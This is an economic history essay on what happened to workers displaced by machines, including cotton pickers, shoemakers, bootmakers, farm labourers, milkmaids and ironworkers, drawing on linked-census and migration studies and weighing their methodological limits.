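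For their estimates, Grove and Heinicke used annual figures for twelve states from 1949 to 1964. They calculated what growers paid to harvest by hand, including transport, housing and recruitment. For the factory wage, they combined what less skilled workers earned in each state with what such workers earned in the Northern or Western state where most of its migrants went. The table gives the percentage of the annual decline in hand-picked cotton that each factor explains in four versions of their model. A negative number means the factor slowed the decline.

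| Version of the model | Cheaper machines | Lower cotton price | Higher non-farm wages | Higher yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand, yields affect both | 47 | 3 | 4 | −24 |
| Supply and demand, yields affect supply only | 10 | 4 | 26 | −27 |
| Single equation | 56 | 9 | −7 | −39 |
| Single equation, allowing for shocks in each year | 65 | 17 | −4 | −32 |

The second version uses Peterson and Kislev's assumption that higher yields attract more pickers but do not make growers want more of them. Its result is also close to theirs, with non-farm wages mattering almost three times as much as machines. The assumption is hard to defend, because a grower with more cotton on each acre needs more pickers. Even in this version, non-farm wages explain only about a quarter of the decline in hand picking. Peterson and Kislev's 79 per cent is a share of the combined effect of wages and machines,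 not of the whole decline.

Grove and Heinicke's exact percentages are not reliable either. In the first version, cheaper machines alone should have cut pickers' pay by 30 per cent a year, but actual pay fell by less than 3 per cent a year. In the third and fourth, higher factory wages appear to have kept people picking cotton, which makes little sense. Grove and Heinicke attribute this partly to the close correlation between factory wages and yields, which made their effects hard to separate. When they limited the single equation to thirteen years, non-farm wages explained 14 per cent of the decline. Better wages elsewhere therefore did pull workers away, but the size of that pull is uncertain. The evidence for a larger push is stronger because it includes the fall in picking rates, which does not depend on the model.

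The choice of years may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The economic historian Gavin Wright described workers as drawn away in the 1940s and pushed out in the 1950s, and Peterson and Kislev's figures cover the war years.

Federal policy also pushed workers out. Under the Soil Bank, a programme that ran in 1956–1958 and again in 1964, the government paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton. In 1958 growers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 per cent of the acreage they had planted in 1956. Grove and Heinicke estimate that, after allowing for other causes, hand-picked cotton fell by at least 13.8 per cent in the programme's years, about one and a half times the average annual decline. Like the tenants of the 1930s, these pickers lost work both to machines and to cuts in cotton planting.

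### Planters' and workers' accounts

In 1954 two researchers in the Delta reported hearing from planter after planter that "not one family, not one person" had lost a place to machines. The founder of a Delta machinery dealer later said that the mechanical picker had replaced workers but had not displaced them. In South Carolina, 75 to 100 growers bought mechanical pickers in 1950 in case they ran short of labour, but continued to have the crop picked by hand.

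Workers remembered it differently. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, said that the arrival of the mechanical pickers "was the time we was told to leave the farm". A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, described a slower process that began around 1950. At first people picked the whole crop. As more machines came, they picked only the ends of the rows, and eventually most of them picked nothing.

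The tenant's account shows how a planter could truthfully say that he had evicted nobody. A family that depended on harvest pay could not live on what it earned picking the ends of the rows, and might leave without being told to. Some planters also waited until workers left, then bought machines to replace them. But a planter promoting the idea of an orderly change had an obvious reason to describe every departure as voluntary, and the fall in picking rates fits the workers' accounts better.

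### What the migrants gained

Nearly 90 per cent of Black Americans lived in the South in 1910, but less than half did by 1970 (Collins 2020, *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South*). On average, those who left earned much more than those who stayed. *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans* (Collins and Wanamaker 2013) matched 5,465 Black men in the 1910 census to their 1930 entries and estimated the earnings gain from leaving at roughly 80 to 100 per cent (60 to 70 log points).

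More capable men may have been more likely to leave, which would make migration look more beneficial than it was. Migrants already held somewhat better-paid jobs in 1910, but most of the difference disappeared when Collins and Wanamaker compared men of similar background from the same county. They also compared brothers, one who left and one who stayed. Before 1940 the census did not collect data on earnings, so they estimated each man's pay from his job, region and employment status. Their estimates can't show whether a migrant earned less than other men in the same kind of job.

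Boustan (2015), in *The Great Black Migration*, linked the censuses of 1920 and 1940 and found a larger gain, about 130 per cent, or $5,400 a year in 2010 dollars. Comparing brothers gave a similar result. Northern employers tended to treat Black newcomers and Black residents as interchangeable, but not Black and white workers, so the newcomers held down the pay of Black workers already there. She estimated that without migration after 1940, Black earnings in the North would have been about 10 per cent higher by 1970. She put the migrants' gains at $10.2 billion a year and the losses from competition at nearly $4 billion.

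These gains measure how much better migrants did than brothers who stayed. They do not show whether either brother was better off than he would have been without mechanization. Suppose a man earns $3 a day picking cotton and could earn $4 in Chicago. If he moves, he earns $1 more than a brother who stays. If a machine then cuts picking pay to $2, the difference grows to $2. The measured gain from migration has doubled because the brother who stayed is poorer, while the migrant still earns $4.

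The dates are also a problem, because the men Collins and Wanamaker studied had moved by 1930 and those Boustan studied had moved by 1940, before the mechanical picker was on sale. Boustan calculates a total for later migrants by assuming that they gained as much as the earlier ones. Collins and Wanamaker note that some sociologists doubt whether people who left later gained much. Collins shows that by 1960 a relatively large share of Black men aged 25 to 54 was outside the labour force, in the North as well as the South.

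Although migrants earned more, Dan Black, Seth Sanders, Evan Taylor and Lowell Taylor concluded in a 2015 study that migration raised mortality among Black people born in the Deep South in the early twentieth century. They used Social Security and Medicare records. To separate the effect of moving from other differences between movers and stayers, they used the distance from a person's birthplace to a railway line, which affected the chance of leaving.

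The evidence on children is mixed. *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality* (Chapel and Hung, 2024) cites two studies in which migrants' children did better on average than the children of those who stayed. It also cites a 2022 study by Ellora Derenoncourt, who used earlier migration routes to predict which Northern cities would receive more Black migrants. She found that the migration reduced the economic mobility of Black children born in the 1980s, possibly because cities responded with more segregation and policing and because crime rose. Both findings can be true, since migrants' children could do better than those who grew up in the South while the migration worsened the prospects of Black children growing up in the same Northern cities decades later.

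Wages also don't measure what many migrants were escaping. Under Jim Crow segregation, Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting and gave their children inferior schools, and white violence often went unpunished. Hornbeck and Naidu report that after the 1927 flood, the National Guard caught and whipped 21 Black workers who had tried to escape from a relief camp. Leaving this behind was a gain even for someone whose pay did not rise. Collins and Wanamaker describe their figures as gains in income, not overall welfare. The gain in welfare could have been larger or smaller, depending on what people valued in each place and what they gave up to move.

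### The displaced workers who stayed

Studies of migrants include only some displaced workers, along with many people who moved for other reasons. In earlier work, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker, so the average migrant's earnings could have risen even if those who left because of the picker ended up earning less. Some displaced pickers never left the South, and others moved to small towns first and went north only years later.

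Those who stayed could benefit when others left, provided the others were drawn away. Chapel and Hung estimated the effect of Northern demand for labour on Southern counties between 1910 and 1940. For each percentile higher a county ranked in migration out of the South, Black weekly wages there were 1.3 per cent higher in 1940, while white wages did not change detectably. Black boys aged 14 to 16 were also more likely to be in school. This is consistent with the supply-and-demand example in which factories draw workers away. After 1949 pay rates for picking cotton fell, so the people still in the fields did not gain in this way.

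Grove and Heinicke suspect that many displaced workers who did not migrate fared badly. When they wrote, the old cotton belt still had some of the country's worst rural poverty, and the people with the best earning prospects had tended to leave. They cannot test their suspicion directly, because their data count hand-picked cotton, not people. They also think mechanization may have made civil rights reform easier in the long run, because planters who no longer needed a large supply of cheap labour had less reason to defend the system that controlled it. Reform would have helped younger Black Southerners most, since older pickers had fewer working years left in which to use their new rights.

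The federal government had helped pay for mechanization. A 1946 act doubled funds for agricultural research, and public researchers worked with manufacturers and growers to adapt cotton plants, chemicals and ginning equipment to machine harvesting. Petitions for retraining or relocation aid for displaced farm workers failed. Cotton pickers got virtually no such help, though workers who lost jobs to foreign trade later received it through the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme.

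## Following workers and their children through linked records

Farm employment can fall because farmers take other jobs or because their children never start farming. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, used censuses from dozens of countries to measure how much each contributed, and attributed nearly half of the decline to new cohorts entering the labour market.

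The table shows how such a split works, using invented figures for cohorts of equal size. The oldest cohort retires between the two censuses and a new one replaces it.

| Cohort | Share in farming, first census | Share in farming, second census |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 60% | retired |
| Middle | 50% | 40% |
| Youngest | 40% | 30% |
| New | – | 20% |
| All workers | 50% | 30% |

The farm share falls by 20 points. In both cohorts that appear in the two censuses, it falls by 10 points. The method applies the same 10-point shift to every cohort, so without it the new cohort's share would have been 30 per cent rather than 20. The shares in the second census would then have been 50, 40 and 30 per cent, an average of 40. Replacing the oldest cohort with the new one therefore accounts for 10 of the 20 points, and the general shift out of farming accounts for the other 10.

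Porzio and colleagues (2021) measured proportional changes rather than percentage points. In their working paper, they put the contribution of new cohorts at about 40 per cent, after allowing for the possibility that older workers find it harder to move. The contribution varies widely between countries. According to VoxDev's *Human capital growth* (2022), most of the decline in Brazil came from men leaving farming during their working lives, while in Indonesia hardly any did and the young farmed less. Better schooling explains part of the difference between cohorts.

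So a large part of the fall in farm employment is not evidence of how displaced workers fared, although many men did leave farm work. The study compares whole cohorts, not individuals, and cannot show which jobs those who left took or what they earned.

### How linked records isolate a machine's effect

Economists follow individuals by searching two censuses for the same person, usually by name, birthplace and age. A John Ward born in Maine and aged 30 in 1860 should be about 40 in 1870. If two men fit, a cautious researcher discards both. Other methods also compare household members or draw on family trees compiled by genealogists. A missed link removes someone from the sample, and a false link combines the records of two different people, which can make it look as if one man changed trade. Women are especially hard to follow because most changed their surname at marriage.

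Linked records show what became of a worker, but not what would have happened without the machine. Researchers therefore compare places where the machine had a large effect with places where it had little. Because places differ in other ways, they may also compare the affected trade with other trades in the same place. Suppose 70 per cent of shoemakers and 50 per cent of carpenters leave their trades in an exposed county, while in a remote county the figures are 52 and 50. The gap is 20 points in the first county and 2 in the second, so the machine's estimated effect is 18 points.

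This method misses any harm that was the same in every county. If machine-made shoes cut shoemakers' pay by 5 per cent everywhere and by another 10 per cent near the factories, the comparison shows only the extra 10 per cent.

### American shoemakers

In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2 per cent of its workers. The McKay stitcher, which factories began using in 1861, let a less skilled worker sew on soles 60 times as fast as a shoemaker could by hand. Its owner, Gordon McKay, leased the machines for a royalty on each pair of shoes. In 1870 there were about 700 machines, in only 15 counties.

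Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, measured each county's exposure by counting the machines in other counties, giving less weight to counties from which shoes cost more to ship. He linked 30,126 shoemakers, 23 per cent of the total, across the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880, and compared them with other craftsmen in the same places.

Within ten years, shoemakers in the tenth of counties most exposed to the machine were 23 percentage points more likely to have left the trade than those in the least exposed tenth. Cockriel's main estimate is that each standard deviation of exposure raised the rate of leaving by 7.6 points, which implies a slightly smaller gap of 19 points for the most exposed county. Shoemakers in Massachusetts had already been leaving faster in the 1850s, and excluding that state lowers the estimate from 7.6 points to 5. The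 machine still had a clear effect, but probably a smaller one than the main estimate.

In the 15 counties with stitchers, about 19 per cent of the shoemakers already in the trade were working in shoe factories by 1870, for lower pay than shoemakers earned. Elsewhere, shoemakers who were more exposed to mechanization were more likely to become labourers or farmers. They were no more likely than other craftsmen to move over 100 miles. By 1880, the most exposed shoemakers worked in occupations that paid 2.5 to 4.5 per cent less than the occupations of the least exposed.

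These are typical wages for each occupation, not each man's own pay, but the census did ask about property. Among shoemakers who reported property in 1870, the most exposed had about 16 per cent less than they otherwise would have, a loss equal to 1.3 years' wages. The property figures are stronger evidence than the wages because they reflect each man's own circumstances and include those who stayed in the trade.

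Cockriel also used the share of people who left a trade to estimate the total loss. In his model, the value of staying in a trade, relative to the best alternative, is ν × ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share who leave. The parameter ν is measured in years of wages and is larger when workers respond less to differences in pay. His value of ν for adults is 1.61, so a rise in p from 50 to 70 per cent implies a loss of 1.4 years' wages in the value of staying. He estimates that workers already in the trade in the most exposed counties lost up to 2.2 years' wages and their children up to 2.5.

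These totals are much less certain than the property figures. Cockriel's estimates of ν for adults range from 0.79 to 2.36, which would put the incumbents' loss between 1.1 and 3.2 years' wages. For children, he gives a loss of 0.98 years per standard deviation of exposure in one passage and 0.75 in another. The lower figure implies a maximum loss of about 1.9 years, not 2.5.

Other evidence suggests that the children lost out. Before the stitcher, 29 per cent of shoemakers' sons were shoemakers ten years later, compared with 15 per cent or less in the 1860s. In the most exposed counties, shoemakers' children were up to 3 percentage points less likely to be full-time students in 1880, and their occupations in 1880 and 1900 paid up to 7.6 per cent less. The harm reached a second generation, though these records do not test Frey's claim about three generations.

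Other families gained. In the counties with stitchers, the fathers of people entering the shoe industry in 1860 had 40 per cent more property than other fathers. The fathers of those entering in 1880 had half as much as other fathers, so the new factory jobs were going to poorer families. Cockriel estimates the savings in production costs at $95 million and the losses to shoemakers and their children at $65 million.

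### English bootmakers

England's bootmakers mechanized over roughly the same period, apparently with much less disruption. In *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2020) sorted census entries by the task each worker performed. Her preliminary results suggested that about 110,000 men were displaced and 30,000 women became unemployed.

Her later paper reaches a different conclusion. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared between 1851 and 1911 and 144,000 new ones appeared, but existing workers rarely lost their jobs; the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it.

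The speed of the decline explains much of the contrast with America. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that discusses the paper, reports that about two thirds of the old craft jobs disappeared over the sixty years, an average fall of 1.8 per cent a year. If men worked for forty years and their ages were evenly spread, 2.5 per cent would retire each year, so the craft could have shrunk this fast without anyone being dismissed. Employment in the American shoe industry fell by 29 per cent in the 1860s, or 3.4 per cent a year, which is too fast for retirement to absorb.

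Yet workers who stayed in a trade may still have lost pay. British censuses did not record wages, and many handloom weavers had kept weaving while their earnings collapsed. Cockriel points out that an American who only repaired shoes could still call himself a shoemaker, and the same may have been true in England. Some of Vipond's incumbents may therefore have been displaced in the wider sense, with less work or lower pay.

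Women may also have fared worse than men. Binders, who sewed the upper parts of boots by hand, lost their work quickly after the sewing machine arrived in the late 1850s, and their numbers fell by 90 per cent in nearly every county. The new jobs for sewing machinists were mostly in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so a binder elsewhere would have had to move to get one.

Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace of change mattered a great deal because it let older workers finish their careers in the old trade. She thinks workers may not have that protection if artificial intelligence spreads much faster. The retirement calculations support her view, at least for the number of jobs.

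### American farm labourers and farmers

French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, studied American farms between 1910 and 1920, when tractors began to spread. As in the cotton South, farmers might have bought machines because their workers had already left. French therefore relied on differences in the roughness of the land, since tractors and large implements work best on smooth ground. In 1900 smoother counties were no more productive than rougher ones in the same state, but by 1920 they were more productive. Mechanization had no detectable effect on job changes among people outside farming, which suggests that smoother counties were not simply doing better in general.

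Hired labourers were about 10 percentage points more likely to have left farming by 1920 where the value of equipment per acre grew one standard deviation faster. The increase for farmers and their unpaid relatives was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Machines account for at most 9 per cent of all moves out of farming in the decade. The average labourer who left did well, moving into an occupation that paid $1,046 a year in 1940, compared with $777 for all the men who had been labourers in 1910.

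Among those who left, however, men from the more mechanized counties went into occupations that paid about 10 per cent less. They were no more likely to move to another county. Most of the pay gap disappears when French uses national instead of local pay for each occupation, which suggests that these men were crowding into local jobs and lowering wages there.

The 10 per cent estimate is imprecise and covers only labourers who left. If machines pushed out the least capable, their later pay would look low even if leaving had not reduced it. French found no difference in literacy between those who left more mechanized counties and those who left less mechanized ones, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Comparing all labourers, including those who stayed, avoids this problem. There is no clear effect on pay in that comparison, although the estimate is consistent with anything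 from an 8 per cent loss to a 16 per cent gain.

Farmers in the more mechanized counties gained. French estimates that income per farm worker in 1940, after deducting the cost of land and equipment, was $222 higher for each standard deviation of equipment growth, compared with an average of $598. Farmers' sons who worked outside agriculture earned about 17 per cent more in 1940. Sons whose fathers had left farming by 1920 earned about 24 per cent less if they came from a more mechanized county, but this estimate has the same selection problem. French found no detectable difference for hired labourers' sons as a whole.

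The linked sample is also far from representative. It contains about 320,000 men, 6 per cent of those eligible. Black men made up 16 per cent of the eligible group but only 9 per cent of the sample, so the results are a poor guide to what happened to Southern cotton workers.

French then built a model of the whole economy and simulated the same people with and without the new machinery. In the simulation, 84 per cent gained over their lifetimes and 16 per cent lost, and the losses came to 11 per cent of the gains. But the 84 per cent includes people who never worked on a farm, so it does not mean that most displaced workers gained. The model also fits some data badly, as farm labourers' wages rise steeply with age in the census but hardly at all in the simulation.

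### Norwegian milkmaids and Swedish ironworkers

In Norway, young unmarried women did most of the milking until milking machines spread in the 1950s. Between 1948 and 1961, the number of women hired to work on farms fell by 80 per cent. Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*, compared municipalities that had many dairy cows per farm before the machines came with those that had few. Norway's population registry gives everyone a permanent identifier, so the researchers could follow women before and after marriage without matching names.

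*Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (American Economic Association, 2026) describes how women's incomes changed as farms adopted milking machines. For each additional machine per farm, women ranked 4 to 13 percentiles lower in the income distribution during the first five years. The gap began to reverse around year 15, and after 20 to 25 years women from areas with more machines ranked higher than those from elsewhere. Many had moved to towns, earned degrees and found skilled work in services and the public sector. Young men more often stayed, because they could still find work in construction and fishing.

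These women turned 16 in 1970, almost two decades after the machines began to spread, so many had probably never milked for a living. Their experience shows more about young people who grew up without the old job than about the milkmaids who lost it. Some of the early fall in income may also reflect longer schooling, since students earn little.

Ager and colleagues also studied earlier cohorts, using about 380,000 women recorded in rural areas at ages 16 to 25 in the censuses of 1930 to 1970. In the long run, a one standard deviation increase in exposure raised a woman's income rank by one percentile. The gain was modest but in the same direction. The women's children also had more education and higher incomes.

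For displaced ironworkers in Sweden, moving seems to have reduced the loss without removing it. Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant (2022), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, linked Swedish censuses to records of the iron industry. Displaced workers were more likely to move within Sweden, but ended up in occupations that paid around 10 per cent less than those of workers who had not been displaced.

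### Why some did better than others

Neither the speed of job loss nor workers' age is enough to explain who recovered. Women's farm jobs in Norway disappeared much faster than English bootmaking jobs, yet the young women ended up better off. American shoemakers' children were young too, but they left school earlier and went into low-paid work, while the Norwegian women studied longer and entered growing professions. Ager and colleagues found that access to colleges affected whether women moved, so the result in Norway depended on schools as well as age.

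Older workers probably had fewer alternatives. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) found in linked American censuses from the late nineteenth century that older workers were more likely to switch to unskilled physical labour, while younger ones led the move into growing occupations. The Norwegian study does not show how older women fared, although farmers' unmarried sisters and aunts also lost work to the machines.

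Owning land or equipment helped too. A farmer could buy a tractor and keep much of what it added to the farm's output. A shoemaker's main asset was a skill that the stitcher made less valuable, and McKay's leases kept most shoemakers from acquiring the machine. Not all of French's farmers were owners, however, because the census also counted tenants as farmers.

These cases cover only a few trades, and most use occupation as a proxy for pay. Jayes, in *Like moths to a flame*, also found gaps in the quantitative research on job displacement before 1980. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used actual earnings for Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. Workers whose occupations declined lost no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their total earnings on average, but those who had started at the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost up to 8 to 11 per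 cent.
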